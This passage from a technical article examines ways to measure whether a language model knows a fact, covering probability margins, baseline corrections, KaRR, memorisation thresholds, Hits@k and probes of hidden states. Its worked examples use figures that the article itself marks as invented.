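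*Inside-Out* reports a case in which the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The two correct answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs. By summed probability, "Volvo" came second to "BMW" and beat the other three wrong answers, while "Volvo Buses" beat none, so *K* was 3/8. After averaging, "BMW Group" rose from 0.001 to 0.114 and passed "Volvo" at 0.110, so *K* fell to 2/8.

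Alternative names cause a different problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate with a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" more probability than "Canada". If the only correct option is the rare "U.S. of A.", "Canada" wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the total effect as

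$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \left( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \right)$$

where *x* is the question, ℓ runs over the listed answers, and *G*<sub>ℓ</sub> contains every string that means the same as ℓ. The paper also gives a condition under which this can't change the model's choice: the probability outside the listed answers must be smaller than the gap between the top two.

The running example doesn't meet the condition, because the probability outside the three cities (0.957) is larger than the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" (0.038). But other names for Lyon would need at least 19 times the probability of "Lyon" itself to overturn the ranking, and most of the outside probability belongs to generic continuations, which don't name any city.

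Tokenisation affects margins measured at the first token. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, so testers have to score the one that fits the prompt. Ruscio and Thompson join the prompt, a space and the first accepted name, and use the token that results. Because they score only that name, a reply that uses another accepted name can be right even though the margin is negative. Some answers also share a first token, as "New Delhi" and "New York" often do, and a first-token margin can't distinguish them.

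### Correcting for what the model would say anyway

"A" is a common word after almost any prompt, so its high probability after "The capital of France is" has little to do with France. Some measures correct for this by dividing an answer's probability by its probability when part of the question is missing. The table adds two invented baselines to the example. One replaces France with other countries, and the other replaces "capital" with other relations.

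| Continuation | Original prompt | Capitals of other countries | Other statements about France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Lyon | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Holtzman and colleagues use one baseline, the probability *P*(*y* | *x*<sub>domain</sub>) of the answer *y* after a short neutral ending such as "the answer is:", and score each answer by

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

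They tried dividing by the answer's probability without any context, but those estimates varied wildly. If the other countries are the baseline, the ratios are 40 for "Paris", 20 for "Lyon" and 1 for "a". The margin of "Paris" over "a" changes from −1.6 to ln(40/1), or +3.7, so "Paris" now scores higher than "a". Its margin over "Lyon" shrinks from +3.0 to ln(40/20), or +0.7, because mentioning France makes both French cities more probable.

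No single score was best in their experiments. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on three multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Probability | Averaged over length | Divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

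On OpenBookQA, changing the scoring rule raised the same model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on the same questions. A claim about how much a model knows therefore has to include the scoring rule.

KaRR, a measure from Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, uses both baselines. For a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an answer *o*, it takes the geometric mean of two ratios:

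$$\text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)} \times \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)}}$$

For "Paris" this is the square root of 40 × 4, or 12.6. "Lyon" gets 3.2, because it appears more often in other statements about France than as the answer to this one, and "a" gets 1.1. "Paris" therefore ranks first by a wide margin. But under KaRR, a model counts as knowing a fact only if the right answer scores above 22, regardless of how the other answers score. "Paris" is below that threshold, so the model doesn't count as knowing this fact.

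Dong and colleagues set the threshold at 22 so that the share of facts GPT2-XL was counted as knowing would match the share in human ratings. They reported that their measure had an agreement of 0.43 with those ratings, against 0.32 for plain probability averaged over wordings. Ammar Khodja and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 0.43 and got 0.10 on a subset of the same facts.

Dong and colleagues also tested how often KaRR would count a false fact as known, by replacing correct answers with wrong but common ones. KaRR counted 1.9% of the false facts as known, compared with about 17% of the true ones. Plain probability, with its own threshold, counted none of the false facts as known, but only 7.5% of the true ones.

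The next table applies the measures to the running example. The pair-counting rows use only the two rival cities.

| Measure | Comparison set | Result | Does the model know the capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vocabulary margin (Fan and colleagues) | Every other token | −1.6 | No |
| Content-token margin (Ruscio and Thompson) | Tokens with a letter or digit | −1.6 | No |
| Same-type margin | "Lyon", "London" | +3.0 | Yes |
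| Min@2 and Avg@2 (Ammar Khodja and colleagues) | "Lyon", "London" | 1 | Yes |
| *K* and *K*\* (*Inside-Out*) | "Lyon", "London" | 1 | Yes |
| *K* with the check, "a city" implausible | Rivals and all implausible strings | 0 | No |
| Summed log-probability | "a city of contrasts" | +6.0 | Yes |
| Averaged log-probability | "a city of contrasts" | −0.9 | No |
| Baseline-corrected margin (Holtzman and colleagues) | "a" | +3.7 | Yes |
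| KaRR (Dong and colleagues) | None; threshold of 22 | 12.6 | No |

The two token margins are negative because "a" counts as a competitor, while KaRR's result is negative because of where its threshold lies. Only the same-type comparisons directly test whether the model can distinguish the capital from another city, so they are the better guide to whether it knows the fact. The full-vocabulary margin is the right measure for predicting what greedy decoding will print.

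### Thresholds from items the model can't know

KaRR's threshold comes from human ratings of one model. Another way to set a threshold is to score items that the model can't have learned. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) does this to decide whether a model has memorised a passage of text. A passage may have a high probability because the model memorised it or because it is easy to guess, so the researchers also score control passages, which resemble the tested ones in source, format and length but were not in the training data.

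The threshold τ comes from ranking the control scores. With *N* controls and a tolerated false-positive rate α, it is the *k*-th highest control score, where *k* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down. With 99 controls and a rate of 5%, a passage has to beat the fifth-highest control. If the controls are a fair match, an unseen passage will do so at most 5% of the time. The distance above the threshold is

$$\Delta = \log_{10}(\text{score}/\tau)$$

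This has the same form as a margin, except that the competitor is a score from a different item instead of another answer to the same question.

Cooper and colleagues show why the controls are needed. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training period. It also did so for 1.8% of later passages, which were false positives because it could not have memorised them, so without the controls the full 7.5% would have looked like memorisation.

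Thresholds can also be very low. The researchers compared each book with a later one by the same author, and the thresholds for 50-token passages in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. A passage can therefore be far too improbable to appear in any practical sample, yet its probability can still be strong evidence that the model memorised it. A probability of 0.04 for "Paris" therefore isn't evidence against knowledge.

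The same idea can be used to test a margin between rival answers. Zheng and colleagues replaced the real names in their questions with codes, so the model could not know the answers. It still preferred the right answer in 58% of pairs, compared with 71% for real names, and the average margin fell from 3.87 to 0.26. About 13 percentage points of the original preference depended on the real names. Zheng and colleagues attribute the preference that remained with codes to weak biases, for instance towards some types of answer. The codes are only a loose match for the names, though, because they are a different kind of string.

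A tester could measure the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" after the names of 99 invented countries. In the invented baseline for other countries, "Paris" is already 10 times as probable as "Lyon", a margin of 2.3, so most of the +3.0 would be there without any mention of France. "Paris" would pass if the fifth-highest control margin were 2.8 and fail if that margin were 3.2. Failing wouldn't show that the model lacks the fact, because this kind of test limits how often it wrongly credits a model with a fact but not how often it misses one the model has stored.

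## Does a favourable margin or rank show that the model has the fact?

A model can rank the right answer above every alternative without having the fact. The simplest case is a model that ranks the same common answer first for every question of a given type, since that answer will sometimes be right.

### When the subject adds nothing

Suppose an engineer named Ruth Tenby was born in London. A model completes a sentence about her, and then the same sentence without her name. The engineer and the figures are invented.

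| Next token | "Ruth Tenby was born in" | "She was born in" |
|---|---|---|
| London | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Leeds | 0.003 | 0.003 |

"London" leads "Leeds" by ln(0.06/0.003), or about +3.0, with or without the name. The name therefore contributes nothing to the margin, and the model favours "London" because so many sentences about births mention London. Yet "Paris" led "Lyon" by the same margin, so anyone judging by same-type margins would conclude that the model knows both facts.

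Suppose a test covers 100 people, 30 of them born in London, and the model prefers "London" for all of them. It gets a positive margin for those 30 and a negative one for the other 70. The test then counts 30 birthplaces as known, although the model's preference doesn't distinguish between any of the 100 people.

Leaving out the name doesn't catch every case of this kind, because the form of a name can suggest the right answer. Someone who has never heard of the Swedish author Astrid Lindgren might still guess from her name that she was born in Sweden. To separate this clue from knowledge of Lindgren, a tester can also test an invented name that sounds equally Swedish. These figures are also made up.

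| Prompt | Sweden | Germany | Margin of "Sweden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in" | 0.002 | 0.004 | −0.7 |
| Invented Swedish-sounding name | 0.20 | 0.01 | +3.0 |
| "Astrid Lindgren was born in" | 0.40 | 0.004 | +4.6 |

The margin for the real name then splits into three parts:

$$M_{\text{real}} = M_{\text{no name}} + (M_{\text{similar}} - M_{\text{no name}}) + (M_{\text{real}} - M_{\text{similar}})$$

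Here the margin is −0.7 + 3.7 + 1.6. Adding Lindgren's name raises it by 5.3, but any Swedish-sounding name would raise it by 3.7. Only the remaining 1.6 can reflect something the model has stored about Lindgren, and that may not be her birthplace, because her name also appears near "Sweden" in sentences about her books and career.

### Sorting recall from guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to separate these cases in real models. Their method, PRISM, first described in 2024, collects examples of four situations in which a model completes a sentence. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

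| Situation | How the researchers chose examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" → "singles" |
| Guesswork | The prediction has the right type but isn't stable across wordings | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | The prediction is stable, but the person is invented and a surface clue explains it | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
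| Exact fact recall | The prediction is stable and correct, the subject is well known, and no clue explains it | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The researchers counted a prediction as stable if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the sentence. To look for clues, they checked whether the answer overlapped with the subject's name. They also tried two other prompts, one asking where the name was common and one replacing the name with a word such as "She". If the same answer appeared among the top ten tokens for either prompt, they recorded a bias. They judged how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views in 2019.

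A prediction that stays the same across wordings is poor evidence of knowledge. GPT-2 XL predicted "Canada" as the citizenship of "Balo Windhair" in five wordings, although no such person exists. The heuristics set for this model contains 8,352 stable predictions about invented people. Checking several wordings therefore filters out chance predictions but not those caused by a consistent bias.

Saynova and colleagues also re-examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They found that 510 of the predictions probably relied on heuristics and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. The two groups may overlap, so at least 42% of the prompts were doubtful examples of recall.

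Some of their examples of exact recall are also open to doubt. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so the name may have helped the model. In another example, GPT-2 XL completes "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" with "Japan", but the name of this musical style sounds Japanese. The researchers acknowledge that their filters miss some clues and that they had no filter for names of things other than people.

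To see whether the four situations also differ inside the model, they used causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's name, which usually makes the predicted word less probable, and then restores one internal state at a time. The measure is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{normal}} - P_{\text{noised}}|}$$

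If noise lowers a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.10 and restoring one state raises it to 0.30, the share is one half.

In GPT-2 XL, the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name stood out clearly for exact recall, and the late layers at the last token of the prompt stood out for guesswork. Heuristics recall had several peaks of similar size, and generic text had no single peak. When the researchers mixed the three kinds of factual prediction in nearly equal numbers, the average looked like exact recall, although 67% of the examples were something else. A study that averages over all of a model's correct answers can therefore find what looks like a mechanism for recalling facts even if the model produced most of the answers another way.

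Conversely, we can't safely infer stored knowledge from activity in the middle layers. In the 2025 version, Saynova and colleagues report that the middle layers mattered for generic text as well as for exact recall, but a second method, which follows how information moves between tokens, found differences between the two. The heuristics examples also use invented names while the exact-recall examples use well-known ones, so some of the contrast between those groups may reflect how familiar the name is. The results also depended on whether the predictions had high or low probabilities.

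PRISM provides little evidence about a fact that ranks below a generic continuation. It excludes predictions such as "the" and "a" from its factual sets and considers only the top three tokens. In the French example, "Paris" ranks fourth, so PRISM would not collect it from that wording.

Page views are also only a rough guide to what a model has memorised. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found that it rises with a model's size and with how much its training data covers a topic. Together, these explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. This pattern is strong for groups of facts, but it can't show whether a model has memorised a particular one. The link with frequency also doesn't hold in every model. *Memory vs. Context?* put a false capital in the prompt and tested whether models preferred it or the real one. In 17 of 31 models, the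 preference for the real capital was clearly stronger for countries whose names are common in text. In the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the preference had no relation to frequency.

### The right answer among the top 5 or the top 100

Tao and colleagues use a looser standard than a margin and ask whether the right answer is anywhere near the top of the model's list. Their measure, Hits@*k*, is the share of questions for which it appears among the *k* most probable next tokens:

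$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{N^{k}_{\text{correct}}}{N}$$

Tao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 17.2% on DBpedia when only its top token was counted, and 57.9% when any of its top five tokens was. They conclude that the model has stored far more than it expresses.

The second figure doesn't match the paper's detailed results, which give this model 48.3% for the top five on the most popular tenth of entities, and 42.4% and 36.9% on the two less popular groups. The 70-billion-parameter model has 57.8% on the popular group, so the second figure may come from a mix-up between the two models. But even the lower figures are more than twice the score for the top token.

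A bigger problem is the loose definition of a hit. Because models split words into fragments, Tao and colleagues accept any token that shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. This correctly accepts "Oly" for "Olympia", but it also accepts "Long" and "second" for "London", and any token ending in "ing" for "Beijing". Even a generic opening like "the" counts for "Netherlands".

This probably explains why the model scores higher on Hits@1 (17.2%) than when it answers the same kind of question normally (at most 9.8%). Both figures are based on the model's first choice, so they should have been much closer under an exact matching rule.

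The effect grows with *k*, because a longer list offers more chances of an accidental match. If each token matches by accident with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one match among *k* tokens is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model in the study, answered only 1.2% of the questions about popular entities correctly, yet its Hits@100 on them was 75.3%. Accidental matches could have a large effect on that score. The last column of the table shows the scores they alone would produce if 1.4% of tokens matched by chance, a rate we chose to fit the Hits@100 score.

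| Tokens considered | Reported score for Qwen2-1.5B | Accidental matches alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 32.9% | 13.2% |
| 50 | 59.8% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 75.3% | 75.6% |

A small rate of accidents could therefore account for the whole score at 100 tokens. It accounts for less than a third of the score at five tokens, so something else must raise the scores near the top of the list. That could be knowledge of the fact or knowledge of the type of answer. If a model lists several cities after a question about a capital, its list will contain more city-like fragments than a random list would.

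Tao and colleagues give no chance baseline. A simple one would score the same lists of tokens against answers to different questions of the same kind, such as scoring the list for the capital of Washington state against "Sacramento", the capital of California. If Hits@100 is 75% with the right answers and 70% with swapped ones, only the difference of 5 points is evidence about particular facts. Because the swapped answers are also cities, this baseline also corrects for the model's knowledge that it should name a city.

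The authors argue that Hits@*k* measures real knowledge because the gap appears in every subject area and because it ranks models differently from accuracy. But accidental matches would also occur in every subject area, and they would also change the ranking by favouring models whose top 100 tokens are more varied, whatever those models knew. This may be why the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 67.8% on popular books and the 70-billion-parameter version only 44.2%. The authors take this result to show that a larger model doesn't necessarily remember more.

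The scores for obscure entities support the same conclusion. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by almost half, from 9.8% for the most popular group of DBpedia entities to 5.1% for the least popular, but its Hits@100 fell only from 90.5% to 87.1%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model remembers obscure facts but often fails to express them. Accidental matches are a simpler explanation for the small drop in Hits@100, because their frequency doesn't depend on how well known an entity is. Hits@5 fell more steeply, from 48.3% to 36.9%, which again suggests that short lists are better evidence of knowledge than long ones.

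### Removing "unsure"

The same paper's "unsure" filter is a stricter test because the model's whole answer must be correct, so three matching characters are no longer enough. The prompt demonstrated the "unsure" reply with a question about the capital of "Wernythedia", a country that doesn't exist. When a model replied "unsure", the researchers removed that reply from the possible tokens, along with stop words (common words such as "the") and anything shorter than three characters. They then added the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model finish the answer.

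| Model | Normal accuracy | With the filter | Hits@5 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 11.2% | 23.0% | 57.8% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 9.8% | 13.6% | 48.3% | 90.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 16.5% | 16.7% | 32.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 2.4% | 23.3% | 75.3% |

All figures are for the most popular entities in DBpedia. Accuracy more than doubled for the larger Llama model, which is good evidence that the option to say "unsure" had been displacing right answers. It hardly changed for Mistral.

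The gains are far smaller than the top-*k* scores would suggest. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the filter closed about a tenth of the gap between normal accuracy and Hits@5, and in the 70-billion-parameter model, about a quarter. Before filtering, more than half of the smaller model's replies were uninformative ("unsure", blank or similar). Its accuracy rose by 3.8 points overall, so fewer than 8 in 100 of those replies became correct.

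This doesn't put an upper limit on what the models had stored. The filter tries only one alternative, so it misses a right answer that ranks just below a wrong one. It would also fail in the French example, where it would remove "a" and "the" but keep "located", which is longer than three characters and isn't usually on lists of stop words. The model would then continue from "located", and "Paris" would never be tried.

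But some of the gain may not be knowledge either. The filter turns every "unsure" into a guess, and some guesses will be right because the answer is common or the name suggests it. One could estimate how many by applying the filter to invented entities paired with random answers. The share scored as "right" would show how often forced guesses succeed without a stored fact.

### A "perfect oracle"

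*STEM Truth Oracle* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for margins. This self-published preprint, from a research programme whose software, *rho-eval v2.6.0*, is by Bryan Sanchez, tested small models on 97 facts from mathematics and science. It calls the margin a "perfect binary oracle" on a set of 40 facts, reporting that every positive margin went with a correct answer and every negative margin with a wrong one.

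Whether this is a discovery depends on how the paper decided that an answer was correct. Its method is to rank multiple-choice options by log-probability. The usual rule for such tests, as TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC Early Stage Evaluation for LLM Training Competition* describes it, is that the option with the highest likelihood counts as the model's answer. Under that rule, ties aside,

$$M_C(a) > 0 \iff S(a) > S(b) \text{ for every rival } b \iff \text{the model's answer is } a$$

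A positive margin is then the same thing as a correct answer, so the margin would "predict" correctness perfectly for any model and any set of facts, even if the scores were random numbers. With 40 questions and four options each, about 10 right answers would rank first by chance. All of these would have positive margins and count as correct, and the oracle would again have no errors.

The claim would be informative if correctness were measured by a separate test, such as whether the model wrote the right answer to an open question. The paper's summary mentions no such test, so the score is most likely perfect by definition.

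The first version of *STEM Truth Oracle* reports that in statistics the models' average margin was −1.15, although 60% of the answers were correct. This is possible if the positive margins were small and the negative ones large. Six margins of +1 and four of about −4.4 would give that average. The paper also finds that models of every size tended to rank certain kinds of wrong answer above the correct one, including answers that left out a constant or stopped too early. Some of this may be an effect of length, since the paper uses summed log-probabilities, which favour short answers. If so, some negative margins reflect the length of the answers rather than what the model knows about science.

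### Controls that make a margin informative

A positive margin is good evidence that a model has a fact only if the model would be unlikely to produce that margin without the fact. Several controls help to establish this, and they detect different errors.

Removing the subject exposes a preference like the one for London. But the name may still carry a clue, so it is better to swap in other subjects with similar names. Suppose person *A* was born in London and person *B* in Leeds. The tester can compare how strongly the model favours "London" for each of them:

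$$D = \ln\frac{P(\text{London} \mid A)}{P(\text{Leeds} \mid A)} - \ln\frac{P(\text{London} \mid B)}{P(\text{Leeds} \mid B)}$$

Any general preference for "London" appears in both terms and cancels. In the example of Ruth Tenby, both terms are 3.0 and *D* is zero. If the model instead gave *B* a probability of 0.03 for "London" and 0.015 for "Leeds", the second term would be 0.7 and *D* would be 2.3. The model would still rank the wrong city first for *B*, so by an ordinary margin this birthplace would count as unknown. But the comparison would show that the model favours "London" less for *B* than for the other person, as it should. *D* can be positive for one pair by luck, so a test needs many pairs.

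*D* can also be positive because *A*'s name often appears near "London" for another reason, such as a career there. Changing the relation in the prompt helps detect this. If the model favours "London" just as strongly after "*A* went to school in", and *A* went to school elsewhere, then it has probably linked the person with the city without recording how they are connected.

Hard rivals are the wrong answers to which the model gives the highest probability. Using them addresses a different error, in which the right answer ranks first only because the alternatives were implausible. They don't help with Ruth Tenby, because "London" is the model's default answer and will outrank any rival. They are most useful when the right answer is uncommon. If the model ranks "Leeds" above "London" for someone born in Leeds, despite usually giving "London" a higher probability, that is much better evidence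 than another case where it ranks "London" first.

Rivals should also resemble the right answer in length and style. *Judging by the Cover* examined a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and found that many of the true answers were identifiable from surface features. The researchers removed pairs until a classifier that used only such features scored 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. On the 314 removed pairs, a model could have gained a positive margin partly by preferring the way true answers were worded.

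Testing paraphrases shows whether a margin depends on the wording of the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* began prompts with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and recorded whether each model then favoured the real capital or the false one. When the statement was followed by a question and "A:", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 favoured the real capital in 0% of cases. This rose to 71% when the statement was followed by "The capital of Poland is", and to 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The model's parameters were the same each time, so its stored knowledge can't have changed. Rewording probably has a smaller effect on ordinary prompts, which don't contain a false answer, but a margin from a single wording is still weak evidence that the model has or lacks the fact.

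The experiment also shows that a prompt can easily supply an answer. Stating the false capital twice made Pythia models of every size favour it in 85% to 97% of cases. If the repeated statement had been true, the right answer would have had a positive margin whether or not the models had learned it. Testers therefore have to keep the answer out of the prompt, including any worked examples.

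## Can a model hold a fact that its outputs do not rank first?

In the running example, the outputs rank "Paris" below "a" but above the rival cities, so a same-type margin is enough to detect the fact. If the outputs ranked a wrong city above "Paris", that margin would be negative and the fact would count as unknown, though the model might still have it. Each layer of the network produces a hidden state for each token, a list of a few thousand numbers, which could contain information that never reaches the output probabilities. Researchers look for such information with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from hidden states.

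*Inside-Out* makes the most detailed case that such facts exist. It defines hidden knowledge by comparing scoring methods. Let *T* be a score computed from hidden states, and *E* the set of all scores that one can compute from output probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

$$\bar{K}(T) > \max_{S \in E} \bar{K}(S) + \Delta$$

Here *K* is the share of a fact's correct–incorrect answer pairs that a score ranks correctly, *K̄* is the average of *K* over the facts, and Δ is an allowance for chance differences. By this definition, the fact in the running example isn't hidden, because its *K* is already 1 and no probe could raise it.

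### The experiment

The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. The researchers left out questions about capital cities because there are only about 200 capitals, so a lucky guess is more likely.

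Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question. The database's answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it by hand. Another language model then marked every candidate as correct or incorrect, and was more than 99% accurate according to human checks. The questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidates on average, so random scoring would seldom rank a correct answer above all the wrong ones.

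Three scores used only the outputs: the probability of the answer, that probability averaged over the answer's length, and the model's own judgement of the answer. For the judgement, the researchers showed the model a question with a candidate answer and asked it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score was the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

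The fourth score came from a probe. It takes the hidden state *h* that the model produces after processing the question and the candidate, and computes

$$T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on 2,000 other questions. The researchers trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

The researchers trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. The greedy answer was the correct example, and a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2 was the incorrect one. If they had also used questions that the model couldn't answer, most of the wrong answers would have come from unfamiliar questions, and the probe could have scored well by detecting familiarity. That wouldn't help it rank several answers to the same question, which is equally familiar each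 time. If they had invented the wrong answers, the probe could have learned to detect probability instead of correctness, because invented answers tend to be improbable. The researchers describe both problems as risks and didn't test whether either would have occurred.

### What the probe found

The probe had a higher average *K* than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best output score, which would be, for example, ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

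Of the scores based on the model's outputs, the model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct always performed best. A model can therefore recognise a correct answer that it is unlikely to produce. In the study, hidden knowledge is only what the probe detects beyond this judgement, so an answer that the model recognises when asked doesn't count. The probe added fairly little for Llama.

The table shows how much the scores can differ. It gives Gemma's four scores for the six candidates on the question about the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

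| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Averaged over length | Model's own judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
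| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When asked to judge the answers, Gemma rates "Volvo Buses" as highly as "BMW Group", so it can recognise the right answer but can't distinguish it from a wrong one. Only the probe ranks both correct answers highest.

The example is not conclusive. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct, so it would have rejected all six answers if used as a true-or-false classifier. The name "Volvo" also appears in the question, and a probe that favoured answers resembling the question would have produced a similar ranking. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole correct answer, but this one remained because it contains only part of "Volvo Buses". It would help to know whether Gemma's training data stated who makes the bus, but *LUMOS* points out that studies of this kind rarely check what a model saw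 in training.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would have had a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no wording of the correct answer had appeared and the database's wording had a probability below 0.01.

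The researchers also used the scores to choose a final answer from the candidates.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the correct answer added by hand | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The 32.0% measures how often the probe would pick the right answer if the model could be made to suggest it. No one could reach that figure in practice, because adding the correct answer requires already knowing it. The last row shows that for about a fifth of the questions, the samples included a correct answer but the probe preferred a wrong one. The researchers suggest that some of these correct samples were lucky guesses.

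The model with the largest gap in *K* did not gain the most accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap, but using the probe raised its accuracy only from 22.7% to 23.7%, while Llama's rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. *K* counts every pair, so a probe can improve it a lot without moving the correct answer to the top. The table also omits the model's own judgement, the strongest of the output scores. Choosing answers by that score might have produced some or all of the same improvement.

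### Could a better output score close the gap?

The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the researchers tested only three. They say these approximate the full set and cover the two main approaches, producing an answer and checking one. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked poorly.

A model's logits are a fixed function of its final hidden state, and they far outnumber the values in that state (about 128,000 against about 4,000 in the smaller Llama 3). Anyone who knows the function can therefore usually recover the state from the full list of output probabilities, so a probe on the final state would also count as an output score. Taken literally, the definition covers only information that is readable in earlier layers and lost before the last one.

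The comparison in *Inside-Out* may also favour the probe, which learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores had no training. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question–answer pairs and compared its outputs with a probe on the original model. The trained model's outputs were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims, while the probe was 1.7 points better on general yes-or-no questions. Training the output score in *Inside-Out* on the same examples as the probe would make the comparison fairer.

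Some apparent hidden knowledge disappears with a much smaller correction. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The smallest model, a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, replied "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe could nevertheless separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

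The model's logits already carried much of this apparently hidden knowledge. The difference between the logits of "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. "YES" always had the higher logit, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid, so subtracting one constant from the difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the logit difference had an AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.989 for the probe, so the probe added almost nothing.

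This kind of bias can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting a constant from all of them doesn't change the order. Gemma does have the bias too, since it gave four of the six companies in the Volvo example more than a 0.9 probability of being correct. The result from Villuri and colleagues is a stronger objection to studies that compare a probe only with the answers a model prints. Their task also put the premises in the prompt, so it tested reasoning about supplied information rather than recall of stored facts.

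### Calibration and disagreement

Liu and colleagues examined cases where a probe and a model's outputs disagree, using GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on two-option questions. The last column uses a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's.

| Test | Outputs | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
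| SciQ (science exams) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

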